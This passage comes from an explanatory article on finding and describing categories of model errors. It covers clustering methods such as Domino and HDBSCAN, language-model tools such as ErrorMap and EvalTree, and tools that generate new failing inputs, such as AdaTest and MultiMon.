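| ELECTRA | 51% | 47% | 38% | 18% |

The groups carried over to new examples, but flagging the model's least confident predictions, without using groups, achieved most of the same improvement over random choice. On the grammar dataset, Edisa flagged 38 of 1,043 sentences, and BERT had misclassified 24 of them. BERT's 38 least confident predictions included 21 errors, three fewer. BERT misclassified about 22% of the random sample. If that reflects its error rate on the whole dataset, Edisa flagged only about a tenth of its errors.

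On this small dataset, Edisa's results depended heavily on its settings. When Hua and colleagues gave the embedding much less weight, Edisa flagged 65 sentences, and only 38% were errors. When they gave it much more weight, or skipped the step that compresses it, Edisa flagged a single sentence, which BERT had judged correctly. On a dataset about five times as large, the share of errors among the flagged examples stayed between 54% and 63% over the same range of weights. So a cluster analysis of a few hundred errors needs at least one repeat with different settings before anyone relies on the groups.

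### Why questions group by topic

Neither Edisa nor Domino's formula applies directly to models like GPT, because both need a fixed list of possible answers. A question like "What date is 30 days after 15 January 2023?" has no such list. An analyst could use "right" and "wrong" as the classes, but then the embedding alone would have to separate the different kinds of mistake.

An embedding of the question is bad at this, because it contains no information about what the target model did with the question. In two of the errors from the hand-coding example, the model left out one end of the range, once for a course that runs from 4 to 9 May and once for a museum that opens from Tuesday to Sunday. An embedding would probably place the course question nearer to "How many days are there from 25 February to 3 March 2028?", where the model skipped a leap day, than to the museum question. When Hua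 and colleagues ran Edisa on embeddings alone, the groups seemed to collect sentences with similar meanings, and errors that shared a grammatical feature, such as negation, were more scattered than with the full method.

One remedy is to embed a description of the mistake along with the question, as ProbeLLM does. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang and colleagues leave out the original task text and embed a summary of the failure with its cause, trigger, correction and the stage of the task at which it occurred. These texts have similar embeddings because they all describe agent failures, so they subtract the average embedding from each one. They then link failures whose embeddings are still very similar, and a judge model decides the unclear cases among close neighbors.

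Links alone can join unrelated failures. If failure A resembles B and B resembles C, all three end up in one group, even if A and C have little in common. ProbeAgent therefore splits a group unless its members are, on average, more similar to each other than any of them is to an outsider. This check raised the descriptions' agreement with a judge model's reference verdicts from 78.0% to 91.8%. It also made the groups small, with 1,244 failures producing 536 descriptions, or one for every 2.3 failures.

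Clusters built from descriptions of mistakes are more useful for fixing errors than for predicting new ones, because they are defined by the model's outputs. Including what triggered each mistake in its description helps link the clusters to a kind of input.

A clustering algorithm can also use features from inside the target model, which a program can compute before anyone grades the answer. These features may reflect how the model processes a question as well as what the question is about. Using them requires the model's internals, which companies that sell access to a model rarely share.

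### How many groups?

*K-means* is the simplest common clustering algorithm. The analyst chooses a number of clusters, k, and the algorithm places k centers among the points. It then assigns each point to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. K-means puts every error in a cluster, including errors that resemble no others. *HDBSCAN*, the algorithm ProbeLLM uses, groups points that lie in dense regions and leaves the rest unassigned as noise.

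Suppose 120 of the 200 errors in the first example form tight groups, one of which contains the 30 leap-day errors, and the other 80 are all different. K-means would still assign each of those 80 to a cluster. If ten of them land with the leap-day errors, a quarter of that cluster has nothing to do with leap days, and the analyst may write a vague description to fit them all. HDBSCAN would leave the 80 out and give cleaner groups, but those groups would cover at most 60% of the errors. The cleaner groups seem a better starting point for finding categories that predict errors, as long as the analyst reports how many errors were left out.

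With HDBSCAN, the analyst has to set the minimum cluster size but not the number of clusters. The algorithm can also merge groups that aren't clearly separated into one huge cluster. This happened in *FailureScope* (2026), which grouped tasks largely by which models failed them and got one cluster of 278 tasks.

Other methods choose the number of groups with a formula. PlaneSpot uses the Bayesian information criterion, which scores how closely the groups fit the data and subtracts a penalty for each extra group. GEORGE, an older method that d'Eon and colleagues compared with Spotlight, uses a silhouette score, which measures whether points are closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other one. It produced 11 clusters on the Amazon reviews, and the three with the highest losses only partly matched Spotlight's regions. GEORGE clusters each class separately, so one of the three contained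 only favorable reviews, many of them in Spanish. Someone who saw only that cluster could easily miss that the classifier labels unfavorable Spanish reviews correctly.

A formula can find a number of clusters that suits the data but not the purpose. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) clustered short titles of agents' failures, merging clusters until the distance between them passed a threshold. This usefully joined titles such as "Lack of Final Answer" and "Missing Final Answer", but most clusters still had only one to three members, and the result changed with the threshold and the embedding model. Plumb and colleagues found two settings of Spotlight that did almost equally well on average but differed clearly on broad and narrow slices. There may be no single setting that is best for all of a model's weaknesses, and without planted slices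 there are no known weaknesses to tune the settings against.

### Asking a person about a few errors

A little human judgment can replace some of this guesswork. In *active slice discovery*, a program picks an example and asks a person whether it belongs in a slice. A small classifier learns from the answers and picks the next example, often the one it is least sure about. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Jigsaw dataset of online comments, which models have to classify as toxic or harmless. The dataset's existing labels replaced the person's answers.

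The researchers compared two representations from Llama-3.1-8B, a language model by Meta. One was the model's raw activations. The other came from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that converts those activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The table shows how accurately a classifier recognized members of the "disagree" slice, which is based on readers' reactions to a comment.

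| Representation | Classifier | Labels used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | Neural network | 250 of 12,504 | 85.8% |
| Raw activations | Linear | 3,500 | 81.0% |
| Sparse features | Neural network | 1,460 of 12,416 | 82.2% |
| Sparse features | Linear | 1,000 | 83.0% |

The best result needed only 2% of the labels, though the neural network also needed careful tuning. Sparse features helped the simple linear classifier but made the neural network worse, so neither representation was better overall. Accuracy is also a lenient measure here, because a classifier that always answered "no" would score 80% if 80% of the comments lay outside the slice.

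The number of labels needed depended heavily on the kind of slice. With the linear classifier and sparse features, a few hundred labels were enough for comments that mention women or Christians, which share typical words. For reaction slices such as "disagree" and "sad", accuracy barely improved with fewer than 1,000 labels. Kinds of mistake may well be closer to the reaction slices, because the same mistake can occur in questions with no words in common. The experiment also started from slices that people had already defined, so it shows that a few labels can extend a known category to more cases, but it didn't test how to find new categories.

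### From cluster to category

After an algorithm groups the errors, each cluster still needs a name. Domino ranks thousands of phrases as possible names by comparing their embeddings with the cluster's average embedding. On photographs with planted slices, the right name or a synonym ranked first in 35% to 41% of tests, depending on the kind of slice. For text, a language model can read the examples in a cluster and write a description, as in some of the methods Stringham and colleagues tested.

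Clusters also lack an explicit boundary that people can apply to a new case. Whether a new question falls inside a cluster depends on the embedding model, the settings and often the other points in the dataset. For Domino, it also depends on the correct label, which nobody has for a new input. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) describes explicit boundaries in the form of short programs that check text while a model is writing it. Anyone can read, run and dispute these programs. One of them checks for three operations that don't exist in MLIR, a language used to build compilers, and it matched 35.0% of one model's MLIR errors.

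Some image research now starts with a description of a possible error group, then tests it. In *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), called SliceLens in an earlier version, language models propose conditions such as "bicycle lying on the ground". A model that handles both images and text scores how well each object fits the condition, and the method keeps the condition if errors become more common as the fit improves. On slices that experts had defined for object detectors, 73% of the top ten matches were correct, compared with 63% for earlier methods. The check for rising errors uses the steepest slope in any stretch of the data, so some conditions may pass by luck.

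The error rate measured inside a cluster is even less reliable, because the algorithm chose the members partly for being wrong. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a classifier that correctly handles 90% of photographs of zebras with people. A method that returns only the other 10% makes the classifier appear to fail on all such photographs. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) notes that models often do no worse than usual on the full set of examples that a discovered slice's description covers, so people who look only at the examples Domino returns can be misled. The real error rate for "zebras with people" has to be measured on all such photographs, including the ones the classifier got right.

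## How do language models write failure categories?

A language model can read errors far faster than a person, and it can put into words what they share, which a clustering algorithm can't. But giving it only a list of failed questions and asking what they have in common can mislead, as the leap-day example showed. If 90% of the errors and 90% of the right answers are word problems, "The model fails on word problems" would fit most of the errors without helping anyone predict new ones.

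### Comparing failed and passed inputs

The language model therefore needs examples that the target model got right as well as examples it got wrong. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for describing how any two collections of text differ.

1. *Propose.* GPT-3 reads five texts from each collection and completes a sentence that begins "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". Repeating this with different texts gives 60 candidate descriptions.
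2. *Verify.* A second model takes 400 random pairs, each with one text from either collection, and judges which text fits the description better. The output is the five descriptions that most often point to the right collection.

The second step uses a larger sample because a description based on ten texts may fit little beyond those ten. The researchers tested the method on 54 text classification tasks for which people had already described one of the two classes, for example as "is about sports". They then judged whether any of the five descriptions came close to the human one, without knowing which system had written each description.

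| System | Tasks with a close match |
|---|---|
| Smaller GPT-3, no verifier | 4 of 54 (7%) |
| Smaller GPT-3, with verifier | 17 of 54 (31%) |
| Smaller GPT-3 trained for the task, with verifier | 33 of 54 (61%) |
| Larger GPT-3 trained for the task, with verifier | 41 of 54 (76%) |

The verifier alone quadrupled the number of matches. GPT-3 had apparently proposed many good descriptions already, but they were hidden among bad ones.

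The method can also expose a shortcut that will cause errors later. On a dataset of text messages, it identified hyperlinks as a sign of spam, and Zhong and colleagues report that classifiers trained on this dataset always treat hyperlinks as spam. These classifiers are therefore likely to mislabel harmless messages that contain links.

In a follow-up, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, called the task D5 and collected 675 problems to try it on. Some of these compare inputs that a model got right with inputs that it got wrong. D5 scores a description by its *validity*, which for error analysis is:

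validity = share of failed inputs that fit the description − share of passed inputs that fit it

The leap-day category fits 30 of the 200 failed questions (15%) and 20 of the 800 passed ones (2.5%), so its validity is 12.5 percentage points, compared with zero for "word problems".

Validity tends to favor broad categories, though. A description that fits 60% of the failed questions and 40% of the passed ones has a validity of 20 points, well above the leap-day category's. But it covers 120 wrong answers and 320 right ones, an error rate of 27%, not much above the average of 20%.

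D5 divides each collection in half. The system proposes descriptions from one half and discards those that don't separate the two collections there at a strict significance cutoff (p = 0.001). Human raters then measure the validity of the remaining descriptions on samples from the other half, which the system had no access to. The two halves are kept apart in the same way as a discovery set and fresh inputs.

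A description can have perfect validity and still be useless. Zhong and colleagues give the example of comparing high-scoring and low-scoring essays to learn about style, where "achieves higher scores" is true by definition. Output-defined categories such as "arithmetic slips" have the same problem in error analysis. D5 therefore includes the user's goal in the prompt. GPT-3 proposed relevant descriptions 31% more often when the prompt included the goal.

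The comparison still finds correlations rather than causes, as Zhong and colleagues warn. If leap-day questions are longer than the others, "long questions" will also have positive validity, even if length has no effect on the model's performance. The same limit applies to image classifiers, for which *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to turn such comparisons into testable hypotheses.

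### Rewriting a description until it fits

A language model that sees only the members of a cluster tends to write a description that also fits many other cases. In *DISCERN*, Menon and Srivastava (2024) used one language model to correct another. Their target models were small text classifiers for questions, news articles and tweets about COVID-19.

DISCERN clusters all the texts in a validation set by their embeddings and keeps the clusters with above-average error rates. GPT-3.5 describes each of these clusters, and a second model, Mixtral, checks which texts inside and outside the cluster fit the description. GPT-3.5 then uses the results to rewrite the description. The checking and rewriting repeat until the description fits more than 80% of the texts inside the cluster and fewer than 20% of those outside, or until five rounds have passed.

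For one cluster of news articles, the first draft was about legal and regulatory challenges in the internet and technology sectors. The final version said that such issues "are debated in various news articles". The change is small, and a person might apply both versions the same way.

The 20% limit also allows descriptions that mostly fit texts outside the cluster. Suppose a cluster has 50 of 1,000 texts. A description at the limits would fit 40 texts inside the cluster and 190 outside, so fewer than one in five of the matching texts would belong to the cluster. The loop checks how well the description fits the cluster, but not whether the classifier does badly on the other texts that fit the description.

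In a user study, 24 participants saw either example texts from a cluster or a description of it, then judged whether new texts belonged to the cluster. The researchers had picked outside texts that resembled the ones inside, but participants with descriptions were still right 79.2% of the time, compared with 62.5% for those with examples. Participants didn't have to predict whether the classifier would get a text wrong.

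Menon and Srivastava also used the descriptions to generate 1,000 extra training examples for the classifiers. On news articles, accuracy rose from 75.8% to 83.4% with the rewritten descriptions and to 81.0% with the first drafts. The difference was under one point on the other two datasets. When GPT-4 wrote the descriptions instead of GPT-3.5, the first drafts did almost as well as the rewritten ones on news articles and slightly better on questions. Descriptions from a stronger model may therefore need less rewriting.

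### ErrorMap: categories of mistakes

Two recent systems, ErrorMap and EvalTree, use language models to build a whole set of categories. ErrorMap categorizes mistakes in the answers, while EvalTree categorizes the skills needed to answer the questions.

In ErrorMap, by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, a judge model receives a question, the wrong answer, the reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct answers by other models. It lists what a correct solution requires and checks the wrong answer against each requirement, quoting the relevant passage. It then identifies the first major error, because later mistakes often follow from it, and gives that error a short title. For example, GPT-4o was asked what the medicine Tasmar contains. It named the active ingredient and explained what the drug does, but didn't list the inactive ingredients. The judge model titled this error "Omission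 of Required Ingredient List".

A language model then reads the titles in batches of up to 500 and writes a list of categories with descriptions. It revises the list after each batch and reviews it once more at the end. It then assigns every title to one category, and can repeat the process within a category to form subcategories.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues built ErrorAtlas, a list of 17 categories, from a sample of about a tenth of each model's failures on each dataset. The Tasmar answer falls under "Missing Required Element", which occurred in 31 of the 35 datasets and for 82 of the 83 models. Because this mistake is so widespread, it deserves attention from anyone who trains models, but the category is very little help in predicting which questions will cause it.

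Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that about 44% of errors on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH, three benchmarks designed to require difficult reasoning, were not mainly reasoning errors. For example, the model had miscalculated, miscounted or left out part of the answer. This is the best argument for sorting errors, because someone who knew only that the model had failed a reasoning question would often be wrong about the cause. The figure depends on what counts as reasoning, however. Computation errors made up 22% of all errors on these benchmarks, and many people would count a faulty derivation in a mathematics problem as bad reasoning. If computation errors counted as reasoning errors, the 44% would fall to about 22%.

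The checks on ErrorAtlas relied mostly on other language models:

- **Fit to the errors.** The 17 categories accounted for 95.2% of the sampled errors. But they came from the same errors, and some are very broad. "Logical Reasoning Error" could take in a great many different mistakes.
- **Choice of category.** A judge model saw each error with its assigned category and another category picked at random, and preferred the assigned one 92% of the time. This is an easy test, because most random alternatives are plainly wrong. A miscalculation is hard to confuse with "Inappropriate Refusal" but easy to confuse with "Counting/Enumeration Error", and a random draw from the 16 other categories would produce that pairing only once in 16 times. The 92% therefore leaves room for a lot of confusion between neighboring categories.
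- **Diagnosis.** A judge model accepted 91.1% of the diagnoses it was shown. When the researchers reworded the diagnosis prompt and compared 100 pairs of titles by hand, however, 25 pairs named different errors. The others differed only in how specific or complete they were.

The researchers also rebuilt the list with a larger sample and reworded prompts, and 88% of the original categories reappeared. When they used a smaller model and half the data, only about half of the categories reappeared, but these included most of the common ones.

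None of these checks tests whether the categories predict anything, and ErrorMap can't give their error rates because it sorts only wrong answers.

### How well do automatic error notes match human ones?

ErrorMap depends on the judge model's diagnosis of each error. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues, 2025) compared such diagnoses with human ones. The researchers wrote down what had gone wrong in 297 outputs from 12 datasets, covering tasks such as translation, school mathematics and answering questions from retrieved documents. Several language models then described the most important problem in each output. Another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, decided whether each description identified the same problem as the researchers' note.

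GPT-4o's notes matched the human notes in 66.3% of cases. The open model Qwen-2.5-32B did best, at 68.7%, and a much smaller Qwen model reached 30.7%. Claude's decisions added some uncertainty, since the strongest models tested as judges agreed with a person in only 85% to 90% of 50 trial cases.

The match rate varied widely by task. GPT-4o's notes matched in 94.1% of cases for turning pizza orders into a structured form, but in only 19.0% for answering questions from a lifestyle forum. A developer who relied on the two-thirds average could badly overestimate how often the notes match on a task like the forum questions.

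Some mismatches were real mistakes. In one case, a grading program rejected an answer because it didn't contain the reference name in Russian letters. GPT-4o attributed the rejection to extra information in the answer, but extra information can't stop a program from finding a name. In another case, the output stopped because it reached its length limit, and GPT-4o described it only as incomplete. That description is correct but wouldn't lead a developer to the setting that needs changing.

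Chirkova and colleagues probably made the task easier than usual by leaving out outputs that had several problems or whose reference answers seemed wrong. But the models were from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well make fewer logical mistakes. Better reasoning still wouldn't determine how specific a note should be.

Grouping the notes was harder than writing them. Chirkova and colleagues had a language model take one note at a time and either add it to an existing category or start a new one. They compared the resulting groups with those made by people, using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance. GPT-4o scored 0.14 with this method and 0.15 when given all the notes at once, while k-means on embeddings scored 0.05. On artificial notes, made by rewording a fixed set of problems, the one-at-a-time method scored 0.73. It could therefore recognize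 the same problem in different words, but it often grouped real problems differently from how a person would. Part of the gap on real data comes from differences in the notes, because the model grouped its own notes rather than the ones people wrote.

For the pizza orders, the human annotator had separate categories for wrong toppings and wrong variables, and the language model merged them into "Entity Mislabeling". Someone could check whether a new order lists toppings, but it's much less clear which orders would lead to "entity mislabeling".

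### EvalTree: categories of skills

*EVALTREE* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the benchmark's questions instead. It builds a tree of the skills they test, then searches for branches where the target model does badly.

1. *Annotate.* GPT-4o mini reads each question with its reference solution and writes a phrase for the skill it requires, leaving out the details of the question.
2. *Embed.* Another model turns each phrase into an embedding.
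3. *Divide.* K-means splits the questions into two to ten groups, using the silhouette score to choose the number, then splits each group again in the same way. Each group is a *node* of the tree.
4. *Describe.* GPT-4o mini names each node by summarizing the descriptions of the nodes below it.

These steps don't involve the target model, so the same tree can be used for any number of models. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of the questions about counting combinations and arrangements, but 49.1% of those about analyzing geometric relationships with trigonometry.

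EvalTree uses a binomial test to decide which nodes are weaknesses. The user sets a threshold accuracy, and the test gives the probability that a model with exactly that accuracy on the node would get as few questions right as the tested model did, or fewer. A node passes if this probability is below 5%. If the 50 leap-day questions formed a node, the model would have 20 right answers. The node would pass with a threshold of 60%, where the probability of 20 or fewer right answers is about 0.3%, but not with a threshold of 50%, where it is about 10%.

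Every child node with at least 20 questions must also pass. Otherwise EvalTree moves further down the tree, so it doesn't report "algebra" when only abstract algebra is the problem. EvalTree doesn't correct for the number of tests, so some nodes may pass by chance. Zeng and colleagues leave it to users to account for this when choosing the threshold.

#### Three comparisons with other methods

Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with two other methods. TextDiff, which adapts the 2022 contrast method, shows 50 failed and 50 passed questions to GPT-4o, asks it for 20 weaknesses, and keeps those with the lowest accuracy. QualEval has a language model write a flat list of 20 skills for the whole benchmark and assigns each question to two of them.

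The comparison most relevant to prediction tested the target model on questions that had not been used to find its weaknesses. A judge model decided which of these questions tested each named weakness. The target model did worst on the questions matched to EvalTree's weaknesses, as measured by accuracy on MATH and by how often its response beat another model's on a set of real chat requests.

Some of the individual weaknesses these methods listed were not areas where the model did much worse than average. Llama 3.1 8B answered 48.7% of the MATH test questions correctly. TextDiff listed "matrices and determinants" as a weakness, but the model got 60% of those questions right. EvalTree listed numeral systems, where the model scored 46.5%, close to its average. EvalTree also listed polynomial equations and their complex roots, where the model scored only 16.7%.

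For the second comparison, Zeng and colleagues invented ten weaknesses and simulated a model that had them. In the most extreme version, the model was right 70% of the time on ordinary questions and 14% on questions that tested one of the weaknesses. The table shows how well each method recovered the invented weaknesses on MATH when it named ten. Precision is how far the questions that fit the named weaknesses also fit an invented one, and recall is how far the named weaknesses cover the questions that fit the invented ones.

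| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 (combined score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalTree | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| TextDiff | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| QualEval | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

The other methods covered more because their descriptions were broader. For an invented weakness in Vieta's formulas, which relate the roots of a polynomial to its coefficients, EvalTree named the formulas, while TextDiff named polynomials and their roots in general. The comparison may somewhat favor EvalTree because the invented weaknesses were skills written in the style of its annotations.

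In the third comparison, the weaknesses that each method identified guided the writing of 128 new training questions. Training on EvalTree's questions raised Llama's accuracy on MATH from 48.7% to 52.4%, which was 2.5 times the gain from questions based on a general description of mathematics. On DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming tasks, EvalTree's questions raised another model's score from 29.2% to 36.9%. Both gains were larger than those with TextDiff or QualEval. When a different clustering algorithm built the tree, the DS-1000 score fell to 33.4%, while the MATH score barely changed. The gain therefore depends partly on how the algorithm divides the questions.

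Finding 20 weaknesses on MATH also took about 20 times as much language model use with TextDiff as with EvalTree, and about eight times as much with QualEval.

#### From MATH to CollegeMath

EvalTree's greatest strength is that its categories can sort a question before the target model answers it. Zeng and colleagues used this to test whether weaknesses found on MATH would also appear on CollegeMath, a separate benchmark. They labeled each new question with a phrase describing a skill, embedded the phrase, and moved down the tree by choosing the closest cluster at each step. If a question landed in a node where the model had done poorly on MATH, they counted it as a likely failure.

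They did this for three target models, and accuracy was generally lower on questions from weak nodes than on questions from strong ones. It also tended to fall as they made the threshold for a weakness stricter, though the results fluctuated where few questions were left. The ranking of weak and strong nodes therefore carried over between the two benchmarks, but the error rates didn't necessarily, because the benchmarks differ and a threshold set on one has no direct meaning on the other.

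The test also had a flaw in how it assigned skills to questions. EvalTree's annotator reads a solution along with each question, but CollegeMath provides only final answers, so the test used GPT-4o mini's responses as solutions, and some of these may have been wrong. GPT-4o mini was also one of the three target models, so the skills used to categorize its errors depended partly on its own attempts to answer the questions. The categories are fully input-defined only if the solution comes from another source or the annotator works without one. A new question from a user usually has no reference solution.

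#### A weakness that came from the voters

A node can be weak even when the model isn't at fault. Zeng and colleagues built a tree for Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' responses, and ranked 64 models at each node. At a node about inclusive and ethical communication in sensitive contexts, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 ranked well below Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B, two much smaller models.

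The researchers read the requests in this node and found that many asked for toxic content. An automatic filter flagged 19.5% of the node's requests, compared with 4.7% across the whole site. When one response was toxic and the other wasn't, voters at this node preferred the toxic one 86.8% of the time. The stronger models had often refused such requests and lost votes as a result.

The 86.8% may be based on few votes, since it equals 33 out of 38, but the comparison across the whole site shows the same pattern. Voters there chose the toxic response about half the time and rated the harmless one as better in only 28% of cases. The node did predict where GPT-4 would lose votes, but its description misleadingly suggested that GPT-4 was bad at ethical communication. Discovering this required reading the requests and responses as well as the tree.

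### Cross-tabulating questions and mistakes

ErrorMap and EvalTree have complementary gaps, and an analyst can fill both by labeling each error by skill and by mistake. Suppose a system like EvalTree sorts the 1,000 questions from the leap-day example by skill. Because its annotator leaves out details, it may group the 50 leap-day questions with 150 other date questions under "calculating the time between two dates". A system like ErrorMap then sorts the 200 wrong answers by mistake.

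| Skill required | Questions | Right | Arithmetic slip | Skips 29 February | Other mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time between two dates | 200 | 160 | 5 | 24 | 11 |
| Multiplying three-digit numbers | 120 | 70 | 45 | 0 | 5 |
| Everything else | 680 | 570 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 60 | 24 | 116 |

The multiplication row includes the link between slips and three-digit numbers from the earlier example. It also gives the overall error rate on these questions, 42%, so an analyst can predict where and how the model is likely to fail.

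Neither system alone would flag the date questions. The model gets 40 of the 200 wrong, which matches its average error rate of 20%, so EvalTree would not report them. The mistake labels show 24 answers that skip 29 February, but not how often the model handles that date correctly. A list as coarse as ErrorAtlas might even group those 24 with the 60 slips under "Computation Error".

All 24 are in the table's date row, so the analyst has a reason to split it. Of the 200 date questions, 50 have an interval that includes 29 February. The model gets 30 of those wrong (60%), compared with 10 of the other 150 (7%). The new leap-day category is input-defined.

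## Can a category's description be used to produce new failures?

If a category describes a real weakness, someone who knows only its description should be able to write new inputs that the target model gets wrong. To test this, a person or a language model (the writer) reads the description, without seeing the original errors, and writes new inputs. The target model answers them, and the *success rate* is the share it gets wrong:

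success rate = wrong answers to the new inputs ÷ all new inputs written from the description

The writer shouldn't see the original errors, because small changes to them would probably produce more failures even if the description were wrong.

Suppose a writer uses the description "date intervals that cross a leap day" to write 50 new questions, and the target model gets 30 of them wrong, an error rate of 60%. A writer who starts from "word problems" would probably get a rate near the model's average of 20%. "Arithmetic slips" describes only the answers, so the writer would have to guess which questions cause them.

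Writing inputs is much quicker than collecting them from real use, but the result then depends on who writes them and how.

### AdaTest: searching with a person

Early tools generated new inputs to find failures rather than to evaluate category descriptions. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) introduced AdaTest, in which a person and a language model search for failures together. A test is an input with an expectation about the output. For example, a sentiment classifier should not label "I am a racial minority" as negative. People sort the tests into topics, which are similar to failure categories.

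1. *Propose.* GPT-3 reads about seven tests from a topic and writes 25 to 150 similar ones.
2. *Run.* The target model processes all of them, and AdaTest puts the likeliest failures at the top.
3. *Filter and group.* A person looks at the top few, keeps the valid ones and sorts them into topics or new subtopics.
4. *Repeat.* The tests that the person kept go into GPT-3's next prompt, so its proposals move toward inputs that are both valid and hard for the target model.

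The person's main role is to judge whether the proposed tests are valid. GPT-3 also proposed that "I am tired of being silenced" should not count as negative, which is plainly wrong. Repeating the steps can turn a passing test into a failing one. One user started with "This is not good", which the classifier gave no chance of being positive. A few rounds later, the user reached "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the classifier called positive with 94% confidence.

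Ten people with a background in machine learning tested a commercial sentiment classifier and GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, for eight minutes per task. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, an older tool in which people write tests from templates. Another 24 people without technical training looked for harmless political statements that a content filter would label toxic. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as when they wrote every statement themselves. They always used AdaTest second, so practice may explain part of the increase, but Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that it accounts for a factor of 2.5 at most.

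These results measure how fast people can find failures, not how often the model fails. Earlier CheckList tests had covered some of the same topics with the same sentiment classifier. The classifier failed 4% of the tests on clearly positive sentences and none of the tests on negated positive sentences, yet the participants found many failures in these topics. For instance, it labeled "I really liked this place" correctly but labeled "I really like this place" neutral. The CheckList tests, which were built from templates, probably missed some weaknesses because they varied so little. But the failures found by searching, like any list of errors, can't be used to calculate a better error rate.

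### AdaVision: testing the finished descriptions

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduces an image counterpart, AdaVision, which retrieves existing pictures instead of generating new inputs. A user enters a topic such as "stop sign", and CLIP finds matching pictures in a collection of five billion. The user marks a few as passed, failed or off-topic. The next search combines the topic's embedding with those of up to three marked pictures, preferably failures. GPT-3 also suggests further topics. Forty people used both AdaVision and a version without the adaptive parts, for 15 to 20 minutes each, and found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision.

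Gao and colleagues then tested the topics on pictures that users had not seen. For each of six objects, including bananas and brooms, they took the five topics in which users had found the most failures. They searched for each topic by name alone and labeled the first 50 new pictures that fit. The target model was ViT-H/14, a strong image classifier.

| Source of the descriptions | Failures on matching pictures |
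|---|---|
| AdaVision topics | 28.5% |
| Domino, two ways of writing captions | 7.3% and 8.6% |
| Object name only ("a photo of a banana") | 1.3% |

The classifier failed on 28.5% of the pictures in the AdaVision topics, about 20 times its failure rate on pictures retrieved using only the object's name.

The Domino figures exclude captions that made no sense or didn't mention the object, which made up a third of the captions from one version and over 60% from the other. Even a sensible caption could predict failures poorly. For example, the classifier failed on only 10% of new pictures that matched "A woman sitting on a chair holding a broom". AdaVision's users could see more pictures from a topic and reword it if the classifier did well on them, whereas Domino captioned each cluster without this check. Some of AdaVision's advantage may therefore come from testing and revising the descriptions,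 which other methods could also do.

### MultiMon: a success rate for each category

*Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) measured the success rate of each description separately, without human involvement. The paper's system, MultiMon, tests CLIP's text encoder, which turns text into embeddings that many image generators use. If "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups" have nearly the same embedding, a generator will probably draw much the same picture for both, and at least one will be wrong.

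1. *Scrape.* A program searches a collection of sentences for the 150 pairs with the most similar CLIP embeddings, considering only pairs that a second text model rates as different in meaning.
2. *Categorize.* GPT-4 reads the 150 pairs and describes the general kinds of failure they show. It named 14 kinds across two collections.
3. *Generate.* GPT-4 writes 82 new pairs from each description. A pair counts as a success if its CLIP similarity is above 0.88.

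The average success rate was 71%, but individual categories ranged from 1.2% to 100%. The lowest rate was for homonyms (words with more than one meaning), where only one of the 82 new pairs confused CLIP, even though GPT-4's description of the category was as plausible as the others. Nobody would have known this from the description alone, which is a good reason to run the test.

However, the results depended heavily on which language model wrote the new examples. For seven of the categories, Tong and colleagues also gave GPT-4's descriptions to two other language models.

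| Category | GPT-4 writes | Claude writes | GPT-3.5 writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quantifiers ("few", "many") | 98.7% | 65.8% | 0% |
| Past, present and future | 96.2% | 97.0% | 4.2% |
| Swapped roles ("a girl pushing a boy") | 91.5% | 100% | 76.4% |
| Absence or presence of an object | 91.5% | 90.2% | 11.4% |
| Subtle differences | 86.6% | 100% | 80.3% |
| Homonyms | 1.2% | 51.1% | 0% |

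If GPT-3.5 had been the only writer, the quantifier category would have seemed useless for producing new failures. GPT-3.5's pairs had an average similarity of 0.74, compared with 0.95 for GPT-4's, so they probably differed in more than the quantifier. A low success rate can therefore mean that the writer misapplied the description, and trying a second writer is an easy way to check. Negation is the most reliable category in the table because all three writers succeeded with it every time.

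A category's success rate also depends on what the pairs are about, so no single figure is its true rate. The "granularity" category covers differences in intensity, such as light rain versus a heavy downpour. GPT-4's pairs for it succeeded 62.5% of the time in general, 94.6% when they had to be about self-driving cars, and 38.5% when they had to be about the game Pokémon Go.

Researchers had already documented some of these failures, so GPT-4's training data might have included them. Tong and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4 to list CLIP's failures without showing it the scraped pairs. Its answer included only two of the 14 categories, homonyms and subtle differences, and new pairs written from those two descriptions produced failures 4.9% and 53.7% of the time, respectively. So the descriptions depended heavily on the scraped pairs.

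#### From similar embeddings to wrong pictures

CLIP similarity only approximates what users care about, which is whether the picture is right. Tong and colleagues therefore ran 100 of the pairs through image generators, choosing one of four at random for each pair. They did the same with 100 baseline pairs, for which GPT-4 had derived its categories from random caption pairs instead of confusing ones. Two of the researchers compared each picture with both captions and decided which it matched, if either, without knowing which system had written the pair. The generators got at least one picture wrong in 80.0% of MultiMon's pairs and 20.5% of the baseline pairs.

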